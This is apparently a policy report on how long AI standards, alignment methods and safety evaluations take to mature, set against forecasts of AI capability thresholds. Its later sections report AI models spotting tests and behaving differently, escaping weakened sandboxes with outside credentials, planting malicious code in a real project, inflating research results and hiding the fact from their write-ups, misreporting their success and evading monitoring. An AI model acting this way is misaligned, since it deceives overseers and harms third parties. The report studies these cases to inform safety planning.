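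In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with one that matched the final Act. It lists ten subjects, including risk management, the quality of datasets, human oversight and cybersecurity. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision. CEN-CENELEC had said in April that the standards would not be ready until 2026 (Euronews, 2025).

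In October 2025, the target was the end of 2026. Several standards were later expected only by April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. The target for those standards has therefore slipped by two years since the first request.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to get through every stage. It covers how a company governs, documents and controls the development of its AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Adoption came 38 months after the first request, and citation came after 41 months.

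In July 2026 the standards on risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity were all still drafts, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. The logging standard gives an idea of when the others might arrive. JTC 21 had planned to open it for public comment in January 2026, as part of a longer document that the committee later split into three. But the Slovenian edition of the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is dated 1 July 2026, which suggests that public comment started more than five months late. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), has the same date.

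EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the start of public comment to adoption, and another three months to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the logging standard in mid-June 2027. Companies would then have five and a half months to apply it before the postponed duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin in December. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission would probably have to extend it.

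If the standards are late again, the European Commission has two substitutes. CADE reports that the Commission is preparing guidelines, which would explain what it expects of companies but would not be binding. The AI Act also lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", binding technical requirements that replace missing or inadequate standards. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning to use this power but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

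### The fast track and the protest against it

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the emergency measures the two bodies adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The regular working groups would receive these drafts for information and final comments before the public saw them. If the national bodies approved a draft at the public comment stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote.

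Several members of JTC 21 objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences (CMS, *Speed vs Safety*, 2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that their existing rules allowed the shortcut, that it was temporary and that everyone could still comment.

The fast track has a drawback even if nobody is excluded. When CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, they leave the public's comments for the next version of the standard. The first version may therefore contain mistakes that someone has already pointed out, and companies will design their systems to meet that version.

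It is hard to tell how much time the measures have saved. Skipping the vote saves about two months. The small drafting group could save more, but the expected date for several standards still moved from the end of 2026 to April 2027, and it might have moved further without the group.

### Why the committee is slow

The Commission blames the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) produces for the standards committee, JTC 21. The experts are volunteers whose employers usually pay for their time. About 200 people registered for JTC 21's meeting in November 2025, but in July 2026 the committee had 35 standards and reports in progress. By then it had published a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, which was not among the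 Commission's ten subjects, but had not finished the one on risk management.

Reaching consensus also takes time. In standards work, consensus means that no important group keeps opposing a substantial point, so the experts have to deal with each serious objection instead of outvoting it. In late 2025, the risk management group was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft, which would take more than 66 hours of meetings at ten minutes each.

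Another cause is that the science is unsettled. Smith explains that in some areas the Commission has requested standards for things nobody yet knows how to do well. Experts can usually write down what good companies already do, but in these areas they have to invent part of the method and then agree on it.

The drafts also have to fit the law. The Commission decided that an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, could not cover the Act's rules on quality management because its concept of risk differed too much from the Act's. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Later that year the cybersecurity group had to rewrite its draft thoroughly after another review. The Commission now assesses each draft before public comment begins, which adds work early but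 should prevent a rejection at the end.

Critics also disagree with the Commission about who the experts represent. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied, citing a survey of the committee, that more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities and universities. Outsiders can't check this, because the experts' employers are not public. ETUC (2026) complained in January that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part.

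The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision from November, found no maladministration but suggested ways to make the process more open. Wider participation would probably make the standards fairer, but it would also produce more comments to resolve.

Standards are slow to develop in other fields too. Smith notes that the European cement standard has been under revision for over a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for some of their cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessments.

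### Post-quantum cryptography: time spent on attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took seven years and eight months to produce its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to protect data even from attackers with quantum computers. NIST called for designs in December 2016 and published three final standards in August 2024.

NIST spent the first five and a half years choosing which cryptographic designs to standardize. It accepted 69 designs into the first round, and cryptographers around the world then tried to break them. NIST dropped the weaker designs after each round and announced four winners in July 2022. It needed another two years to draft standards for three of them, collect comments and publish the final versions.

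The long wait gave researchers time to find flaws in designs that had looked safe for years. Rainbow, a digital signature method, was one of the finalists NIST named in 2020. In early 2022, Ward Beullens showed how to recover a Rainbow key in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had standardized its finalists in 2020, it might have told the government to rely on an insecure method.

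NIST made the final choice itself, without needing the votes of 34 national bodies, so most of the time went into gathering evidence. A faster committee procedure would not have shortened that work. More cryptographers might have found the weaknesses sooner, but nobody could have known in advance how many would be enough.

Published standards provide no protection until organisations replace their old encryption. A NIST draft from November 2024 proposed phasing out the vulnerable methods by 2035, more than 18 years after the call for designs.

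### What a year can produce

Some documents appear much sooner because fewer people have to agree on them. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. A year later, NIST published a first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and invited comments until 25 September 2026.

The draft compares AI data centres with the supercomputers used in science, for which NIST already has security guidance. It covers only the computing environment (access, management, computation and data storage) and leaves buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to separate work. Guo and Tomlinson describe their analysis as groundwork for later guidelines, so a data centre cannot yet meaningfully comply with it.

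NIST took a year, from February 2023 to February 2024, to finalize the first draft of its main guide to supercomputer security. If the new analysis takes as long, it will be final in July 2027, and the guidelines will come later. A developer that wants to open a highly secure site in 2029 would have to design it before the guidelines are published.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models went further in less time. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from almost 1,000 participants. They held the first meeting in September 2024 and published the code in July 2025, just over nine months later but about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline.

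Until a harmonised standard exists, companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, but it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity. Companies may also refuse to sign, as Meta did.

Parts of the code are still open to interpretation. Its eighth commitment requires a company to decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks the most serious risks. More than 15 months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analysed what this meant and offered companies a checklist. Clarifying the code therefore used up some of the time saved in drafting it.

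The SL5 Task Force produced the first version of its draft, which covers protection against the most capable states, within about a year of starting work. It could write down what its members thought necessary without having to persuade anyone who disagreed.

| Document | Time measured | Duration | Status | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | First meeting to publication | 9 months | Voluntary, with Commission approval | Presumption of conformity, and signatures from all developers |
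| SL5 draft | Start of work to first version | About a year | Private proposal | Official backing, and several unfinished parts |
| NIST data-centre analysis | Government plan to first draft | 12 months | Official draft, voluntary for companies | Finished guidelines, and everything outside the computing environment |
| EN 18286, as published | First request to adoption | 38 months | European standard | Legal effect |
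| EN 18286, as cited | First request to citation | 41 months | Harmonised standard | Companion standards on the other subjects |
| Post-quantum standards | Call for designs to publication | 92 months | Binding on US federal agencies | Full adoption by users |

The documents cover different subjects, so the table does not prove that formal status alone causes the delay. But the gap between about a year and more than three years is large enough to matter for planning. A developer can start improving its security from an informal draft and correct the details later, but a regulator will usually need a more formal standard before it can fine companies for ignoring a requirement.

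Informal documents can also gain some legal weight without going through a standards committee. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe publicly how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, though developers can still decide how closely to follow a particular document.

### When there is no reliable test

A good test doesn't guarantee a quick standard, as the slow revision of the cement standard shows. Cement is easy to test. A laboratory casts a small block of mortar, waits 28 days and crushes it. For the common strength class 42.5, the block must withstand a pressure of at least 42.5 megapascals. Another laboratory that repeats the test should get nearly the same result.

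The Commission wants the AI standards to have the same qualities. According to its reply to the Ombudsman, it checks that tests are reproducible, that results are objectively verifiable and that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Much of AI safety can't meet these criteria yet. Suppose a standard required a model to refuse to help with making weapons, even when a skilled person tries to trick it. One test team might fail to trick the model in a week while a better one might succeed in an hour, so a pass from the first team would mainly reflect the limits of its skill.

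A committee in this position can write rules about the company's process instead. It can require the company to hire a test team, record what the team tried and have a senior manager approve the release. Such rules are easier to agree on and to check, which may be one reason the standard on quality management was finished first. But a company could follow all of them and still release a dangerous model. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should also generally apply to the product rather than to the company that makes it, so process rules can fill only part of the gap.

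The committee could also specify a weak test and plan to replace it. This gives companies a test to use in the meantime, but they may train their models to pass it, and changing it later requires repeating most of the stages. NIST's approach to cryptography avoids fixing a test too early by letting outsiders attack the candidate algorithms for years. This suits problems where everyone can recognize a successful attack, such as a stolen key, but it is harder to apply to a model that might behave well during every test and badly afterwards.

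The Commission's current request covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. If the Commission requested a standard in January 2027 on testing the alignment of frontier models, and the experts worked as fast as they did on EN 18286, it would cite the standard in about June 2030. Public comment would start roughly a year earlier, so researchers would have until mid-2029 to find a test worth putting in the draft.

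## Bringing alignment research to the point where it can be relied on

One of the best-known alignment methods took about two years to get from a first paper to use on commercial models, and another took about four and a half. No method is yet reliable enough to rule out a catastrophe, so there is no past case from which to estimate how long it takes to reach that level of reliability.

Alignment researchers often find out what the next step is only when they see the result of the last one, and sometimes that result means they have to start again. Soares could give his imaginary research project a critical path of 25 years because he had made up the steps himself, but nobody has a list of the steps for the real project.

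There are also no agreed criteria for deciding when alignment has been solved. When OpenAI announced a plan in 2023 to solve alignment for AI systems much smarter than people, it said that solving the problem included convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that it had succeeded.

Alignment research can also suffer setbacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a document on the models' abilities and risks, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic had previously rated this risk "very low", but incidents during cybersecurity tests made the company less certain.

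### Shown, used and trusted

How long a method takes depends on which of three end points a planner has in mind:

- Shown in a paper: researchers have published an experiment in which the method worked, often on a small model or a simple task.
- Used in production models: a developer trains or checks the models it sells with the method.
- Trusted for a high-stakes decision: people accept the method's result as sufficient grounds for a step that could end in catastrophe if the result were wrong, such as letting AI systems run most of a company's research with little supervision.

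In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic tried to make a case of the third kind for its own models. One of its main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning harmful aims that a model has in many situations without anyone noticing, is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It judges that each argument makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

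Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. But a model that behaved well whenever its situation looked like a test could undermine several of them at once, a possibility the report lists among its limitations. If the claim is false, Anthropic thinks its other safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Outside checks on such arguments are also at an early stage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it requested no redactions. Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees.

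### Learning from human preferences

Developers commonly make models helpful by training them on people's preferences. People compare two of a model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (June 2017), researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that AI systems could be trained on people's judgments with little human effort. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019, and in 2020 it trained a model whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones. In January 2022, 55 months after the paper, the company made models trained this way the default for its business customers, and it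 released ChatGPT that November.

Much of this time passed before there were models worth training on preferences. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the same month as the preference paper. OpenAI released GPT-3, the first model that many companies wanted to build on, in 2020, and the version trained on preferences only 19 months later. A new method could be put into use faster today because capable models already exist.

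Preference learning still falls short of the third end point because people reward answers that look good to them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model flattered its users and encouraged bad ideas. The company partly blamed the extra weight it had given to users' thumbs-up ratings. Preference learning also gives no information about how a model behaves when nobody is rating it.

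### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to supply that information by working out what happens inside a model. This is difficult partly because each of the model's internal numbers helps to represent many ideas at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that translates these numbers into a much longer list, in which only a few entries are active at any moment. Many of the entries, or "features", match something people can recognise, such as a particular city or a bug in a program.

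Anthropic published its first results with sparse autoencoders on a tiny language model in October 2023, shortly after another group reported similar work. In May 2024 it extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models. In early 2025 it trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to identify it. Three succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders, while the team without access to the model's internals failed. Anthropic then used sparse autoencoders in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model in September 2025, about two years after the first paper.

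Other developers were less convinced. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after simpler techniques did better at recognising harmful requests. A method can therefore reach production at one company soon after another has largely abandoned it.

| Method | First paper | First use with production models | Time between them | Trusted for high-stakes decisions |
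|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | January 2022 | 55 months | Not after 114 months |
| Sparse autoencoders | October 2023 | September 2025 | 23 months | Not after 38 months |

The table probably understates how long research takes, because it contains two methods that became famous for succeeding. Many others were never used outside research. Its times also start at publication, so they leave out the work that led to each paper.

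### Two dated goals

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, which would far exceed people at almost every mental task. It promised the project, called Superalignment, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one, then have many copies of it work on alignment.

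In December 2023 the team published experiments on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. A model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, which performed at about the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, better than its supervisor but below its own full ability. Five months later the project's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power. The four-year plan had lasted ten months, too short to show whether its technical schedule was realistic. Planners should count the chance that an organisation stops funding the work as a separate risk to a research deadline.

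In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei set a narrower goal: that interpretability would reliably detect most problems with models by 2027. He bet that researchers would be able to do something like a full brain scan of a model within five to ten years, but worried that AI might advance too fast to leave that much time.

The deadline is four weeks or almost 13 months away, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year. Anthropic now uses its tools in its regular audits. In an audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored the investigator's findings. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, was 36 per cent.

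Detecting this is useful, and older methods would have missed the cases in which the model did not mention a test. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour. In August, Anthropic still warned that some kinds of misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected. This evidence suggests that it had not reached the goal.

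It will also be hard to tell when the company has reached it, because nobody knows how many problems a model has, and so how many would count as "most". Researchers can get around this by planting problems, as in the test with the hidden goal, and counting how many the auditors find. The result applies to real problems only if they resemble the planted ones.

### Two years or many?

Estimates of the remaining work differ widely. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The group does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up the research. It concludes that keeping the risk very small would require many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the US would probably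 need an international agreement. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate one.

Amodei (2026) is more optimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he also announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run, he argues that the danger depends on people's choices. In his view, whether a company loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can look inside it, and whether it is willing to hold it back. With the right choices, he writes, the risks can become "very small".

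Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he expected an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He thinks the time would be well spent because today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

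In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts rather than argues that careful work is enough. Mowshowitz accepts that, in practice, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The dispute is over whether this will still be true of much stronger systems.

Some of the disagreement comes from the two sides aiming for different levels of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a catastrophe is 20 per cent and that each year of careful work halves it. After two years the risk is 5 per cent, which most people would call greatly reduced. Getting below 1 per cent takes five years, and getting below 0.1 per cent takes eight. Amodei's estimate of a year or two and Lifland's of many years could therefore both be right.

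They disagree mainly about whether the risk would keep falling at a steady rate. It might if the methods that work on today's models also worked on superintelligent ones. Otherwise, researchers would have to start again when mistakes are most dangerous.

Lifland's view would look too pessimistic if auditors found nearly all the planted flaws in several successive generations of the strongest models, using methods that outside experts had tried and failed to defeat. Amodei's would look too optimistic if very careful companies still had serious incidents, or if every new generation failed in ways that existing tests missed. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. A planner would want to know in advance which test result would lead the company to that conclusion.

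Some evidence already counts against Amodei's view. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task, and he acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents happened at Anthropic. He replies that the industry needs more time and care, which is reasonable, but it means that the care taken so far was not enough.

### Better behaviour, or better at spotting tests?

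The best evidence for fast progress comes from Anthropic's tests of whether its models break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that the newest model, Mythos 5.2, was less likely to break out. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

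However, Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version, the model considered in 96 per cent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

As a worst case, suppose that Mythos 5.2 recognised 96 per cent of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in them, but misbehaved in the remaining 4 per cent at Mythos 5's rate of 39 per cent. Anthropic would then have measured misbehaviour in about 1.6 per cent of all scenarios, which is lower than the actual result. The score could therefore have improved without any improvement in the model's behaviour outside tests.

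The result for Opus 5.5 makes this worst case less likely. Anthropic's audit found that test awareness shaped that model's choices in 36 per cent of transcripts. If Opus 5.5 had behaved like Mythos 5 in the other 64 per cent, it would have broken the sandbox rules in about 25 per cent of scenarios instead of 3.3 per cent. Training therefore probably improved its behaviour, unless the sandbox tests are much easier to recognise than the audit. Both calculations combine figures from different tests, and a model that considers whether it is in a test may not have concluded that it is.

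*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the effect directly. peralice gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then repeated it with an added line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took only a couple of days and peralice calls the findings very tentative, but they suggest that the newer model is better both at resisting temptation and at noticing when it is being watched.

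Researchers saw the same combination in 2025 when they trained two OpenAI models not to act covertly. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* reports that covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. However, o4-mini also mentioned being in a test about six times as often as before.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that its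 justifications were invalid and that it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation.

Newer models behaved better when AISI repeated the scenario. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they recognised that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the two organisations that know the case best cannot settle this, a regulator could not safely base a high-stakes decision on the improvement.

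Records of ordinary use avoid much of the problem, since the model is doing real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions with AI coding agents. In about 2 per cent, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by reporting that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. Severe attempts to evade monitoring were about as common. Repeating such a study for each new generation of models would show whether behaviour improves outside tests, but it could not safely show how a model acts when it has a chance to cause a catastrophe.

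On balance, the evidence supports Amodei's view that developers can quickly reduce bad behaviour they can observe. It also supports Lifland's doubt that high confidence in a model's alignment is only a year or two away, because that confidence requires a test the model cannot recognise or some other way to check. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "Alignment is not solved".

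### Can AI do the research?

Both sides expect AI to help, so the remaining time depends partly on how good AI systems are at research. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested this by asking two models to invent a better way of training AI after the main stage of training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Human researchers had recently published a successful method, but too late for either model to have seen it. Each model got 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access, and had to do everything from finding an idea to analysing the results.

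GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol reached 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied the useful part from earlier work.

The write-ups were also misleading. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up. People therefore had to check everything, which cancels some of the time saved. The harm would be greater in alignment research, where a false result could lead a company to believe that a dangerous model was safe.

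Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper during training. Astra rebuilt part of the published method and got the best score of any model. Fable 5.1 tried the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. Both had trouble carrying out a known idea, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

The trial covers one task, and its subject was making models more capable. Other results from the same autumn are more favourable to AI:

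- In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those who worked with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as others got in eight with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.
- METR also estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.
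- Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI models on their organisation's own work, which included planning research projects. The best two scored 65 per cent on average.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives a more cautious estimate. In September the company saw no sustained doubling of its pace of development from AI, and it considered the model far from able to replace its researchers. These estimates roughly agree that AI helps a great deal as an assistant but cannot yet run the research alone. They may soon be out of date, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is fast and increasingly hard to measure.

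### Why checkable work speeds up first

Anthropic's newest model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can verify in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Because a program can check every line of such a proof, the AI can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures without taking up anyone's time, and developers get a clear signal to train on. The task in METR's pilot was also easy to check, since anybody can time a program.

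A program can check the results of some alignment work. For example, an AI system can search for prompts that get past a safety filter, make a sparse autoencoder cheaper to train, or improve a monitor's score on a fixed set of attacks. But no program can check whether a monitor would catch an attack that nobody has thought of, or whether a well-behaved model is just being careful not to get caught. Those questions require judging the evidence, which AI is not yet good at. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on biology research, it found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were, much as the models in Epoch AI's trial did.

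The slower part then sets the pace:

time with AI = time for hard-to-check work + (time for checkable work ÷ speed-up)

Suppose a research programme would take four years without AI, with half of that time spent on checkable work and half on work that requires judgement. If AI does the checkable half ten times as fast, the programme takes 2.2 years. Doing it a hundred times as fast saves only about two more months, because the judgement still takes two years. If AI instead made all the work 1.9 times as fast, the programme would take 2.1 years, almost as short as with the hundredfold speed-up.

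If AI also makes the judgements, the problem of trust returns, since a misaligned model might sabotage research that would expose it. The AI Security Institute found that two models from 2026, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the tests. Mythos Preview was also about twice as likely as the older Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage that was already under way.

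Researchers can make more alignment research checkable by building large collections of models with planted flaws and keeping the flaws secret. An AI system could then try thousands of auditing methods on the models and get a score for each method. People have to design the flaws and judge whether they resemble real ones, which takes time, so a company that wants to hand its alignment research to AI in two years would need to start building the collection now.

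## How precisely the AI thresholds can be dated

AI models can already carry out serious cyberattacks, so the deadline for some measures has passed. The later thresholds are much harder to date. Forecasts for AI that outperforms top experts or could overpower people range from 2027 into the next century.

The table matches the preparations to the thresholds they should precede. A measure that helps against several dangers has to be ready for the earliest one.

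| Capability threshold | Measures that should work by then | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cyberattacks | Misuse filters, weight security against criminals and most states | Reached, according to OpenAI |
| Substantial help with biological weapons | Misuse filters, weight security against criminals and terrorists | Disputed |
| Automated AI research | SL5, inspection of models that companies use only internally, reliable checks on research done by AI | Partly under way |
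| Ability to take control from people | Alignment methods trusted for high-stakes decisions, legal power to block a model | Not reached |

OpenAI rates two of its models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, as "Critical" for cyber ability. A model gets this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human guidance, or plan and carry out an attack on a protected target when given only a goal. The public versions have filters against misuse. OpenAI reported that, in tests of ways to bypass these filters, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters, which should have been ready before a model reached the threshold, were therefore in place but incomplete.

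AI models can still improve beyond this threshold. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests by the security company Irregular on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

The threshold for help with biological weapons is harder to date, because researchers can't let people try to make a real weapon and have to test them on harmless substitutes. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model gave dangerous help, although it had not established that it did. A company that waits for proof will date the same threshold later than one that acts when it can't rule out the danger.

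### A test network that fell at the first attempt

AISI measures cyber ability with simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that by December two models had beaten the institute's hardest network, which has stronger defences and no planted way in.

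AISI spent five months designing, building and securing this network, called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

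The result slightly overstates the danger because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the success rate rose from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for its successor. A test like this can confirm that a threshold has been crossed, but not that one is close.

In June 2026, the heads of the cyber agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in a joint statement, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Yildirim, 2026, *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*). They were right, since both "Critical" ratings came within five months. But models had already beaten the small network by June, and the danger the agencies described was already largely visible.

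### Reading a forecast as a spread

For more distant thresholds, forecasters spread their probabilities over many years. The median is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The single most likely year can come well before the median. An 80 per cent interval leaves a one-in-ten chance that the event comes earlier and the same chance that it comes later.

Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. In March 2026, Ord's essay for Forethought reproduced Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The distribution is lopsided because such AI can't arrive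 in the past but could take many decades.

Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term. The AI has a 28 per cent chance of arriving in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after and 24 per cent later. A plan that works only if the AI arrives in the next term, the most likely one, would fail in almost two out of three cases. Kokotajlo's median is four years away, but someone who hears "four years" would probably imagine three to five years and prepare for far too narrow a range.

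Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from about 2029 to 2126 (three to 100 years). He is forecasting a different threshold, AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. AI could match top experts years before it has such an effect, so the difference in definitions probably explains part of the eight-year gap between the medians.

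| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, early 2025 | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Median 2032 |
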